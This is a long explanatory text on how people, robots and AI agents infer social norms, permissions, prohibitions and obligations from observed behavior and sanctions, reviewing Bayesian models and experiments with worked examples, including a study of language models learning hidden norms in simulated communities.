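For an action that nobody takes, the learner has to fall back on a default rule. Scheutz and Little's is "forbidden unless seen", a version of what philosophers call residual prohibition. The opposite default, natural liberty, is "permitted unless forbidden". On the visitors' record, each makes one mistake:

| | Forbidden unless seen | Permitted unless forbidden |
|---|---|---|
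| Laboratory | Forbidden (right) | Permitted (wrong) |
| Courtyard | Forbidden (wrong) | Permitted (right) |
| What the mistake can lead to | A robot keeps people in a smoky corridor | A robot runs into somebody carrying acid |
| What would correct it | A law-abiding visitor crosses the courtyard | Somebody objects or explains the ban |
| In a situation nobody has been in | Nothing is permitted | Everything is permitted |

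If everyone in the record obeyed the rules, "forbidden unless seen" never labels a forbidden action as permitted. "Permitted unless forbidden" never makes the opposite error of labeling a permitted action as forbidden, but it finds no prohibitions in such a record.

A learner with some idea of what visitors want can do better than either. With the earlier figures, the odds of a ban after ten visits are about 21 to 1 for the laboratory and 1 to 47 for the courtyard. If breaking a ban is ten times as bad as needlessly avoiding a permitted route, the learner should stay out of the laboratory but use the courtyard if it needs to. If breaking a ban is a hundred times as bad, the learner should avoid both. In a fire, when needless avoidance may be a hundred times worse than breaking a ban, it should be willing to use both.

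"Forbidden unless seen" also has a logical problem, because it forbids both moving and standing still on any square where the robot has never seen anyone. Sulc's table for the pedestrian crossing failed in the same way.

### Weak and strong permission

Whether anyone could deny that an action is permitted unless it is forbidden depends on whether "permitted" means weak or strong permission, the two kinds von Wright distinguished.

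The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin applied the distinction to this principle in *Normative Systems* (1971). If "permitted" means weak permission, the principle is trivially true, because it only means that whatever isn't forbidden isn't forbidden. If it means strong permission, the principle is the substantive claim that every action that isn't forbidden has a norm permitting it. That claim is false wherever the rules have a gap, for example if they never mention the courtyard.

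Even the trivial version concerns the rules the building actually has, but a learner knows only the rules it has learned. If it treats the laboratory as permitted because it knows of no ban, it is guessing that it has already found all the bans.

Law-abiding behavior can establish only weak permission, which is all "permitted" means in Scheutz and Little's program. The ten visits can't show whether the management ever approved the corridor or the gallery. Strong permission requires somebody to grant it or a written rule that implies it.

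Von Wright also distinguished three kinds of strong permission. An authority may merely undertake to tolerate an action, forbid others to hinder it, or require others to make it possible. A visitor walking through the gallery looks the same in all three cases, at least until somebody tries to block the way.

### Which default people adopt

People who learn a few explicit rules must also decide whether other actions are permitted or forbidden. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught adults small sets of rules and asked about actions that the rules didn't cover. Those who had learned prohibitions tended to think that other actions were permitted, and those who had learned permissions tended to think that other actions were forbidden. In the first two studies, with 114 and 49 people, answers after learning permissions didn't differ significantly from chance,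 but a later experiment with 93 people found a clear difference between the two groups.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, explain the pattern by what a helpful teacher would do. The quickest way to teach the rules is to list the bans if most things are allowed, and the permissions if most things are forbidden. The learner can therefore infer the default from the kind of rule the teacher mentions. People who had learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that a new action was allowed, but this tendency was weaker if the action might do harm.

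Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults and then added obligations. In their story, mice live on a farm with four barns, and there are two rules, about the red barn and the yellow barn. The researchers then asked about the green barn. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated a visit there as follows:

| The two rules | Permissible | Obligatory |
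|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit the red and yellow barns | 5.74 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit the red and yellow barns | 4.02 | 1.32 |

The last row comes from a separate group of 40 adults. Stegall and colleagues interpret it as natural liberty, but the support is mixed. People rated the green barn below the middle of the scale for being forbidden, but their rating of 4.02 for permissibility wasn't significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. Their answers were also spread almost as widely as the scale allows, so many of them must have disagreed.

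Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six. After hearing that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 children said it was not okay to go into the green one. Scheutz and Little's program likewise forbids everything except the obligatory action. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages, found that children who had learned prohibitions were also restrictive about new actions until the age of five.

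All these people learned rules from statements, and the teaching explanation doesn't apply to the lobby. The visitors take the corridor to get to a meeting, and they aren't choosing examples to teach anyone. Seeing people use two routes is therefore much weaker evidence about the other routes than hearing a teacher list two routes as allowed.

Evidence of what people assume also doesn't show what they ought to assume. Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies because it lets people explore new circumstances. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects to Gaus's wider defense of the principle, which relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Stanley Benn. According to the paper, the experiment shows at most that any moral concern gets the benefit of the doubt when it is the only one considered. A delivery robot has to consider the chemists' safety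 as well as its own freedom to explore.

### Why examples favor narrow rules

A learner may also see examples of a rule being broken and have to decide how far the rule extends. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) explains the statistics with dice. A friend picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it twelve times without getting a number above 5. Any of these dice could have produced the rolls, but the six-sided one is the most likely. Each particular roll has a probability of 1/6 on that die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so twelve rolls favor the smaller die by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

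According to the size principle, when several rules fit the examples, each new example supports the narrowest rule most, provided that the examples are random draws from everything the rule covers. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that this principle explains some of the fine distinctions people draw between right and wrong. In the experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people saw examples in which somebody broke a rule by causing an outcome. They extended the rule to other ways of causing such outcomes, but not to cases where somebody failed to prevent one.

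The size principle can't be the whole explanation. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that people inferred the narrow rule from a single example. If the broad rule covered twice as many cases, one example would favor the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. They suggest that people have learned from experience that most rules concern what one does, and expect the same of new ones. The expectation could also be innate.

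This preference for narrow rules could make a learner miss obligations, because a duty is a ban on leaving something undone. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as failing to repay a debt or answer an email, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain how people learn rules against omissions too.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested the size principle more directly. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. The researchers then marked four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule, and asked whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

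| Share of islanders in the marked group | Ratio for a rule that applies only to that group | People who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

The ratios follow from the size principle if the four violations are random draws. For a group of 20%, the ratio is (1/0.2)⁴. People's answers moved in the predicted direction, but far less than the ratios did. Partington and colleagues likewise found that people inferred rules for everyone more often than an unbiased statistical learner would. In their study of 120 children, those aged seven and eight took group size into account, while those aged five and six applied the rule to everyone regardless.

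The size principle could also justify "forbidden unless seen", but only if people chose at random among everything permitted. It would then favor the smallest set of permitted actions that fits the record, which is the set of actions people took. But visitors who care about time would mostly avoid the courtyard even if it were permitted.

### What can safely join the permitted set

A learner that needs certainty can still conclude that some behaviors it has not seen are permitted. Lindner and colleagues prove this for rules that limit an expected total, such as the average noise a visitor makes. If one visitor's behavior makes 4 points of noise on average, another's makes 2, and both are within the limit, then tossing a coin to choose between them makes 3 on average, which is also within the limit. The same holds for any number of behaviors and such limits. It also holds for absolute bans,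 because a mixture of behaviors that never enter the laboratory never enters it either.

The coin toss has to select a whole behavior. Scheutz and Little hope their learner could outdo its demonstrators by combining one shopper's direct route to the baskets with another's direct route to the checkout. Combining behaviors this way is safe if each rule concerns a single step, but it can fail if a rule limits a total across steps. Suppose each visitor may have one free coffee, and one takes it in the lobby and another in the gallery. A learner that records only where people are could combine the two behaviors and take both coffees. If it tossed a coin between the two visitors' complete behaviors, it would take only one.

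Mixtures can sometimes show that an action nobody has taken is safe. Lindner and colleagues describe each behavior by its average totals on a list of features, and assume that every limit applies to a weighted sum of these features. Suppose the building's rules depend only on walking time and noise, and that some visitors come in from the street by a longer route:

| Route | Minutes | Noise | Seen? |
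|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Street entrance | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Courtyard | 3 | 3 | No |
| Laboratory | 1 | 5 | No |

The courtyard is halfway between the two observed routes, so any limit that permits both routes also permits the courtyard. The laboratory is outside their range and might exceed the limit on noise.

The conclusion depends on the list of features. If the list leaves out damage to the courtyard's flower beds, the learner could break a rule that protects them. The safest list counts how often people take each action in each situation. With that list, however, no mixture of the observed visits includes the courtyard, so the learner again forbids every action it hasn't seen.

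In one of Lindner and colleagues' tests, a program learned from simulated cars turning left and right at an intersection, and then had to drive straight ahead. It did so safely and well, using features such as position, speed and heading, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When it couldn't find a solution within the safe set, it stopped before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. A program that could only choose among copies of the demonstrators did much worse, because none of them had gone straight.

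*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that this method was unsuitable for its test environments. It instead describes the safe set with a decision tree, which uses only the most informative features and produces constraints that people can read. Ignoring the other features lets the learner permit more than just mixtures of the demonstrations, but Lindner and colleagues' proof implies that the demonstrations alone cannot guarantee that any larger set is safe.

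## Shared rule or personal taste

If every visitor dislikes laboratories, the record looks the same as if every visitor obeys a ban. But visitors rarely all want the same thing. One may be in a hurry, another may be curious about laboratories, and a third may hate the smell, while a norm would apply to all three. If they all stay out, a norm explains this better than three separate reasons that happen to lead to the same route.

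Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that ordinary people treat a norm as shared by everybody in a setting and a desire as belonging to one person. Observers can therefore combine evidence about a norm from everyone they watch, while watching one person reveals little about what the next person likes.

### Four visitors with different wants

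Suppose four visitors all keep out of the laboratory, and the observer knows what each of them wants. The routes, the walking times and the rule for how people choose are the same as before.

| Visitor | What the visitor wants | Chance of crossing the laboratory without a ban | Ratio for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Each minute counts three times as much as usual | 91% | 10.8 to 1 |
| Curious | Seeing the laboratory is worth a minute's walk | 76% | 4.1 to 1 |
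| Indifferent | Only time matters | 53% | 2.1 to 1 |
| Sensitive | The smell is as bad as two extra minutes | 13% | 1.2 to 1 |

If they decide independently, the ratios multiply to about 110 to 1. Four sensitive visitors would give less than 2 to 1. The hurried visitor alone provides more evidence than 16 sensitive ones, so an observer should focus most on the people with the best reason to break the suspected rule.

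An observer who doesn't know what each visitor wants has to assume something about how tastes vary. The next table gives the ratio for a ban if some people dislike laboratories too much to ever enter one, and everyone else cares only about time.

| Assumption about the dislike | After 10 visitors | After 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody has it or nobody does, and the chance that everybody does is 1 in 10 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
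| Each visitor separately has a 1 in 10 chance of having it | 700 to 1 | Over 10²⁸ to 1 |
| Visitors have it separately, but the share who do could equally well be anything from 0% to 100% | 6 to 1 | 54 to 1 |

The first row is the earlier case, in which seeing more visitors soon stops helping. The second row has no such limit. The third is probably more realistic for an observer new to the building, who can't rule out that nearly everyone hates laboratories. Seeing more visitors still helps in this case, but the ratio grows only about as fast as the number of visitors.

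The record of who avoided the laboratory doesn't show which row applies, so the observer needs to know from elsewhere that tastes differ. People learn this early. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites experiments in which children of about 18 months recognized that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Preschoolers could also work out what somebody liked from choices that were too one-sided to be random.

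### Different tasks, one constraint

Robotics researchers apply the same idea to different tasks instead of different tastes. Chou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but the constraint penalized it for doing so. From demonstrations of a single task, their program inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the study's ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining the ten didn't work either. When the program had to find one constraint that fitted all ten tasks, it roughly recovered the real walls.

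Observing people with different destinations helps partly because they go to more places. A visitor walking to a bench in the courtyard would show that entering the courtyard is permitted, which repeated visits to the meeting room have not shown.

Recovering a constraint exactly takes much more. The proof by Kim and colleagues requires as many different demonstrated policies as there are combinations of situation and action. For 20 situations and five actions, that is 100 policies. Each demonstrator must also have been able to do better without the constraint. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and aim instead for a constraint that works well on average for new tasks of the same kind.

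Their program also receives the reward for each task. Without it, the part that all tasks have in common could be a taste rather than a rule. Lindner and colleagues describe earlier work that splits the reward into one component for the task and another that all tasks share. The shared component could reflect a ban on the laboratory or a smell that nobody likes.

### When people agree without a norm

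Almost everyone shares some tastes. If the laboratory's smell might repel everyone, the earlier limit on the ratio applies again, however much visitors differ in other ways. Watching someone who is unlikely to share the dislike would help, such as a visiting chemist who works with the same chemicals every day.

Visitors may also all skip the gallery because they don't know it is there. If its door looks like a cupboard door, hurried and curious visitors will both walk past it. An observer working from a floor plan could easily miss this explanation, because the plan shows the gallery.

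Imitation also makes people agree. A visitor who doesn't know the building may follow the person in front, who seems to know the way. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* distinguishes this informational influence from pressure to conform. To study it with minimal social pressure, the researchers had people judge hypothetical scenarios instead of announcing their decisions to a group. If the sensitive visitor arrives first and the other three simply follow, the ratio in favor of a ban falls from 110:1 to 1.2:1.

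Philosophers count some imitation as a kind of norm. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarizes a distinction by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to do the same, and a social norm, such as queuing, because they also believe that others think they ought to. Only social norms impose obligations or prohibitions, but both kinds can make people with different tastes behave alike. Alcaraz describes attempts to separate the two by how often people do something, but a fashion may be more common than obedience to an unpopular rule.

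A norm may also apply to only some of the people in the record, as the ban on the laboratory applies to visitors but not chemists. An observer who knows which roles matter can sort people by role, but then has less evidence about each role.

### Tan and Ong's experiment

Tan and Ong asked 200 American adults to judge two short stories, one about an obligation and one about a prohibition. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station but leaves the tray behind. Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops some crumpled paper on a city street while Darcy watches.

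The researchers compared three models of how people think norms and desires lead to action:

- In the **fully connected** model, a norm changes what people want, and both the norm and their desires affect what they do. A norm against littering might make Avery less inclined to litter, and might also hold Avery back when the inclination remains.
- In the **joint effect** model, norms and desires both affect actions, but a norm doesn't change what anybody wants.
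- In the **desire mediation** model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

Some participants supplied the models' inputs, such as how likely Avery would be to drop the paper if Avery wanted to and there was a norm against it. Each model combined these inputs using Bayes' rule. Tan and Ong then compared the results with the judgments of other participants, who estimated how likely the norm and the desires were after learning what the characters had done. They also tested two simpler models, one without norms and one without desires.

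| Model | Correlation with judgments: returning trays | Correlation with judgments: littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The tray story was inconclusive because participants' estimates conflicted with how well the models predicted their final judgments. Participants thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to return it whether or not Bailey wanted to, which contradicts desire mediation. Yet these two models predicted the final judgments better than the fully connected one. Tan and Ong suspect that participants' estimates varied too much for the averages to show which model was right. The fully connected model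 did no better here than the one without norms, so this story is weak evidence that people need the idea of a norm to make such judgments.

In the littering story, the fully connected model best predicted participants' judgments. Participants became less confident that a norm existed after Avery dropped the paper. In the desire mediation model, the littering is explained mainly by Avery's desire to litter, so the norm remains too probable. In the fully connected model, littering lowers the norm's probability in two ways. It is direct evidence that no norm was holding Avery back, and it reveals a desire that a norm would have made less likely. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibition separates the models better because it tends to go against what people want.

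The experiment tested the shared-norm idea only in part. Participants' belief in the norm fell when one person broke it and rose again if a second person objected, so they did combine evidence from two people. But they never saw several people with different tastes do the same thing. Many were also sure of these familiar norms from the start, so seeing people follow them could do little to make them surer.

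### Unfamiliar groups

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, each with 32 adults, using groups whose norms participants could not have known beforehand (*A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*). Participants watched animated groups of five cartoon characters, four of which moved towards a corner of the screen either in a straight line or by jumping. In the third experiment, participants estimated how likely the group was to have a norm of moving in a straight line, and how likely the fifth character was to want to move that way.

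| Characters moving in a straight line | Average belief in the norm | Average belief in the fifth character's desire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 32% | 55% |
| 2 of 4 | 57% | 62% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 68% |
| 4 of 4 | 85% | 74% |

Belief in the norm rose by 53 percentage points from the first row to the last, while belief in the desire rose by only 19. The shared-norm idea predicts this difference, because agreement in a group should be stronger evidence about the group than about what one member wants.

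The best model in this experiment treated norms and desires as independent influences on action, like Tan and Ong's joint effect model. Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement with Tan and Ong. Watching a whole group makes it easier to separate norms from desires, and people may have internalized familiar norms, such as the one against littering, so deeply that they expect others to want to follow them. Both explanations are plausible, but the fully connected model came a close second, and the comparison is based on 32 people.

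Nothing in the animations suggested that the characters had different tastes. The experiment therefore shows that people treat agreement as evidence of a norm, but it does not show that they would give agreement less weight when everyone in the group likes the same things.

### A program that assumes shared norms

Tan later built the same assumption into a learning program, publishing as Zhi-Xuan with Ninell Oldenburg in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. In their simulated world, agents collect apples near a river, and the apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations, and a newcomer learns these norms by watching, without seeing any sanctions:

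1. **List the candidates.** The newcomer considers 68 possible norms, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. Many are versions of one rule, such as cleaning the river when it is 30%, 35% or 40% polluted. Each starts with a probability of 5%.
2. **Predict behavior under each norm.** For every candidate, a planner works out what the agents would do if it were the only norm. The planner normally looks for the best way to collect apples without breaking a prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, it looks for a way to fulfil that instead.
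3. **Compare the prediction with what happens.** If an agent's action was more probable with the norm than without it, the norm's probability goes up. Otherwise it goes down or stays the same. The newcomer updates each of the 68 probabilities separately.
4. **Adopt the likely norms.** The newcomer follows every norm whose probability has reached 95%.

In a simplified example, an agent can either take an apple from somebody else's land, which is worth one point, or walk past, which is worth nothing. If agents choose by the same rule as the visitors, an agent walks past 27% of the time when there is no prohibition. A prohibition with a penalty of one point makes the two actions equally good, so the agent walks past 50% of the time. Each observation of an agent walking past raises the odds of a prohibition by a factor of 1.9, and ten of them raise its probability from 5% to 96%. Seeing an agent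 take the apple lowers the odds by only about a third. A single theft therefore doesn't rule out a prohibition, whereas a single exception permanently cancels an obligation in Scheutz and Little's algorithm.

The newcomer pools its observations of all three agents because it assumes that they know and follow the same norms. But the experiment didn't test whether pooling can separate norms from tastes. An apple was worth one point to every agent, and the newcomer's planner used that value. The newcomer therefore knew what everyone wanted, unlike the observer in the lobby.

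### What the newcomer learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measured recall and precision over 13 runs. Recall is the share of the real norms that the newcomer found, and precision is the share of the norms it adopted that were real.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

After 300 steps, the newcomer had found about four of the five real norms and adopted roughly nine false ones. Watching for longer improved recall but lowered precision. Even so, the newcomer learned far faster than programs that learn by trial and error, which need millions of steps.

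It tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, and its average belief in this duty was still only 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples, so payment often failed, and the newcomer took this as a sign that no such duty existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner should distinguish an obligation that people fail to meet from one that doesn't exist. In the research building, the signature book might be blank because the pen has run out. If visitors searched the desk for another pen, that would be stronger evidence for a duty to sign than the blank page is against it.

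The opposite error produced some of the false norms. The newcomer often learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The agents had no such rule, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such false norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". If the cleaner ever fell behind, a newcomer that believed in this one would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

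Other false norms came from updating each candidate separately. A cleaner who starts work at 30% pollution will also be seen cleaning at 40%, so a duty to clean from 30% and a duty to clean from 40% both gain support. Evaluating whole sets of norms could show that the 30% duty already explains the behavior, but 68 candidates form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, far too many to check. These errors matter less because anyone who follows the stricter duty also satisfies the looser one.

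### Passing norms on

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the agents limited lifespans. Each of the three roles had two agents, and whenever one died, a newcomer with no knowledge of the norms replaced it. The prohibition against eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations didn't persist reliably even with lifespans of 600 steps, and the group eventually forgot all of its original obligations.

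This doesn't mean obligations are harder to pass on in general. The prohibition bound everyone, so a newcomer could learn it from five others, but the obligations depended on roles, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. The agents also reconsidered which uncertain norms to follow every ten steps and often dropped a duty halfway through, so newcomers saw duties fulfilled even less often.

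Assuming that norms are shared can even create norms. Three learners that started without any tried out possible norms, took each other's behavior as evidence and came to agree on a set. Many of these norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. An agent that expects shared norms may therefore help turn accidental behavior into a rule, at least among agents that expect the same.

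### Language models as newcomers

In recent work that builds on this research, Li and colleagues placed AI language models as newcomers in simulated communities. Each model had 200 steps to discover one hidden norm and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, or 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

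Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer depends on seeing others obey the norm, but the models' beliefs hardly improved after they saw this. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief even after seeing others come too close 173 times without any penalty. By contrast, most of the people who tried the same tasks said they had relied at least partly on watching others.

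*Reading the Room* tests whether models can tell a shared norm from a personal habit. The other agents in a debate share their reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every answer. Individual agents also have habits that nobody enforces, such as using a made-up word. The language models copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. One model's summary of the norm listed the required symbol and three personal habits as equally compulsory. A learner that assumed norms are shared could compare the agents and discount whatever only one of them did.

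The newcomers kept copying habits even when doing so hurt their performance. The researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave some agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers who copied these habits ran short of space for both the answer and the norm. With the strongest model, accuracy and norm-following each fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside.

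## Violations and sanctions as evidence

Nobody enforced the sonnets and made-up words that the language models copied along with the real norm, and this was another clue that they were only habits. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treats enforcement as a basic difference between a habit and a rule. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with one whose men bare their heads in church. Both groups behave regularly, but nobody needs to criticize a person who stays home on Saturday, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church has committed a fault and can expect criticism.

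Hart adds two further differences. Where there is a rule, people generally accept that breaking it is a good reason for criticism, and so do most of the people criticized. At least some members of the group also regard the behavior as a standard for the whole group, which Hart calls the "internal aspect" of the rule. Chess players, for example, move the queen in the same way and also have views about how everyone else should move it.

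A camera can record the criticism, demands and apologies that result from these views, but not the views themselves. Such responses mostly occur when somebody breaks a rule or is about to. If all ten visitors sign the book, the receptionist has no reason to call anyone back, and the recording looks the same as it would if signing were just a habit.

### What a rebuke adds

Suppose ten visitors walk around a laboratory, then an eleventh cuts through it and a chemist shouts at them to get out. The first ten may have stayed out because of the smell, but a bad smell gives the chemist no reason to shout at someone willing to put up with it. The rebuke is therefore evidence of a prohibition, regardless of the visitors' preferences.

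A rebuke can come before a violation. If the chemist blocks the door as the visitor reaches for the handle, the observer learns about as much as if the visitor had broken the rule and then been rebuked.

A rebuke for leaving something out points to an obligation. If a visitor walks past the visitors' book and the receptionist calls them back, signing is probably compulsory. It is harder to tell which omission prompted the rebuke, because the visitor also didn't hang up a coat, wipe their shoes or say good morning. To find out, the observer has to compare this visitor with those whom nobody called back.

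### Searching the events before a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their simulated agents walk around a park, eat, and sometimes drop litter. A few agents object to litter by yelling or shaking their heads. The researchers assume that a learner can recognize these reactions as sanctions but doesn't know what they are for. The learner then works as follows:

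1. Whenever one agent sanctions another, it notes the last few things the offender did, for example the last three.
2. It calculates how often each action, and each sequence of actions, appears in these notes.
3. It treats everything that appears often enough as a candidate prohibition.
4. It asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is really forbidden.

In an example with ten sanctions, the offenders had littered and eaten before all ten, but had walked somewhere before only four. With a threshold of 50%, the learner has four candidates: eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating. It needs the last step to determine that eating is not prohibited.

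The learner could have found out for itself that eating without littering doesn't draw a rebuke if it had also looked at agents whom nobody sanctioned, since some of them eat and keep their litter. In the research building, everyone the chemist shouts at may have signed the book a minute earlier, so this algorithm would flag signing as possibly forbidden.

The same researchers' method for obligations does make the comparison, because it has to find a missing event. In their example, restaurant waiters sanction customers who don't tip. The learner first looks for what the sanctioned customers have in common, such as paying and then leaving. It then looks for unsanctioned customers who did the same things in the same order, but with something extra in between. If they all paid, tipped and left, tipping becomes a candidate obligation.

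For the visitors, the extra event would be signing. But if everyone who signs also picks up a badge, the learner can't tell which omission annoyed the receptionist and again has to ask.

The agents who punish litterers act on their own views about how others should behave, which the researchers call personal norms. In one test, only four of 100 agents punished littering, yet eventually every agent concluded that the society had a norm against it. Hart would probably not have counted the four agents' disapproval as a social rule at the start, because he requires people in general to treat the criticism as justified. If so, the learners were mistaken at first, but they may have created a norm by all coming to believe there was one.

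### Combining sanctions with choices

Cranefield and colleagues wanted a method that works whether people usually obey or often don't. Its candidate norms concern places on a graph, and there are three kinds of obligation, each with a matching prohibition:

| When it applies | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| On every trip | Visit n at some point | Never visit n |
| After reaching c | Go straight to n | Don't go straight to n |
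| After reaching c | Visit n at some later point | Don't visit n at any later point |

None of the candidate norms is a permission. Each starts out half as probable as the hypothesis that there are no norms, which gives it odds of 0.5. After every trip, the program multiplies these odds by one likelihood ratio for the sanctions and another for the route.

The ratio for sanctions depends on three probabilities:

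- Somebody punishes the traveler after a step for reasons that have nothing to do with norms (1% in the experiments).
- Somebody notices a violation (99%).
- Somebody who has noticed a violation sanctions it (99%).

After a violation, a sanction can be either a response to the violation or an unrelated punishment, so its probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. After any other step, only an unrelated punishment is possible.

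| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | 0.9803 | 0.0197 |
| The step doesn't break it | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If there are no norms, the bottom row applies to every step. A sanctioned violation therefore multiplies a candidate norm's odds by about 98, and an unsanctioned one divides them by about 50. A step that doesn't break the norm leaves its odds unchanged, so sanctions provide no evidence about a norm that nobody breaks. Evidence about such a norm has to come from the route.

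To learn from the route, the learner needs to know the traveler's destination and the possible plans for getting there, perhaps from a public timetable. The model assumes that the traveler decides whether to respect the norm on this trip. A traveler who respects it chooses at random among the plans that don't break it, and one who doesn't chooses at random among all the plans. Like Oren and Meneguzzi's method, this compares a plan with its alternatives, but it produces a probability instead of a list of suspected norms.

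### One update by hand

The eleventh visitor illustrates how the two ratios combine. The candidate norm is "never enter the laboratory". There are four routes, and visitors disregard norms on 1% of trips, the standard rate in the experiments.

- **Route.** Without a ban, the visitor crosses the laboratory with probability 1/4. With a ban, only a visitor who disregards it would do so, which has a probability of 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025. The ratio is 0.0025/0.25 = 0.01.
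- **Sanction.** The chemist shouts, so the ratio is 0.9803/0.01 ≈ 98.
- **New odds.** 0.5 × 0.01 × 98 ≈ 0.49.

The odds of a ban have hardly changed. The shout is strong evidence for a ban, but the crossing is almost equally strong evidence against one, because visitors in this model very rarely ignore bans. If the chemist had said nothing, the odds would have fallen to about 1 in 10,000.

Meanwhile, the odds of a ban on the courtyard rise from 0.5 to about 0.67, simply because the visitor didn't go there. Under such a ban, a visitor would choose the laboratory with probability 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.3325, compared with 0.25 without it. After someone is shouted at in the laboratory, the program therefore assigns a higher probability to a ban on the courtyard than to one on the laboratory.

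Better assumptions would correct this. If the learner assumed that visitors disregard norms on 30% of trips, the crossing would be much less surprising, and the same shout would raise the odds of a laboratory ban to about 15. The learner could also account for people's preference for short routes. Cranefield and colleagues' formula allows plans to have different weights, but they weight all plans equally in their experiments. With weights based on walking time, the first ten visits alone would favor a laboratory ban far more strongly than a courtyard ban.

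### The comparison on a graph

Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with the two older approaches on a random graph of 35 places. One of those approaches searches the events before sanctions, and the other compares plans. The learner had to discover seven norms from 20 trips, and the researchers repeated each test 50 times.

They measured behavior instead of counting correctly identified norms, since different norms can rule out the same routes. Precision is the share of the learner's own trips that obey the real norms. Recall is the share of all acceptable trips that the learner is willing to make. After 20 trips, the averages were:

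| Violation rate | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Searching before sanctions: precision / recall | Comparing plans: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods failed because they inferred too many restrictions. After a few trips, they rejected nearly every route, including the acceptable ones. The Bayesian method performed much better, but its precision was around 60%, so the learner still broke a norm on about four trips in ten.

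Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favor their method, because they wrote the hidden norms in its own language and the older methods may be unable to express some of them. They still consider the comparison valid because it measures behavior. That only partly answers the objection, since a learner that can't express a norm will also have trouble obeying it. However, the losing methods were earlier work by members of the same team, who had little reason to make them look bad.

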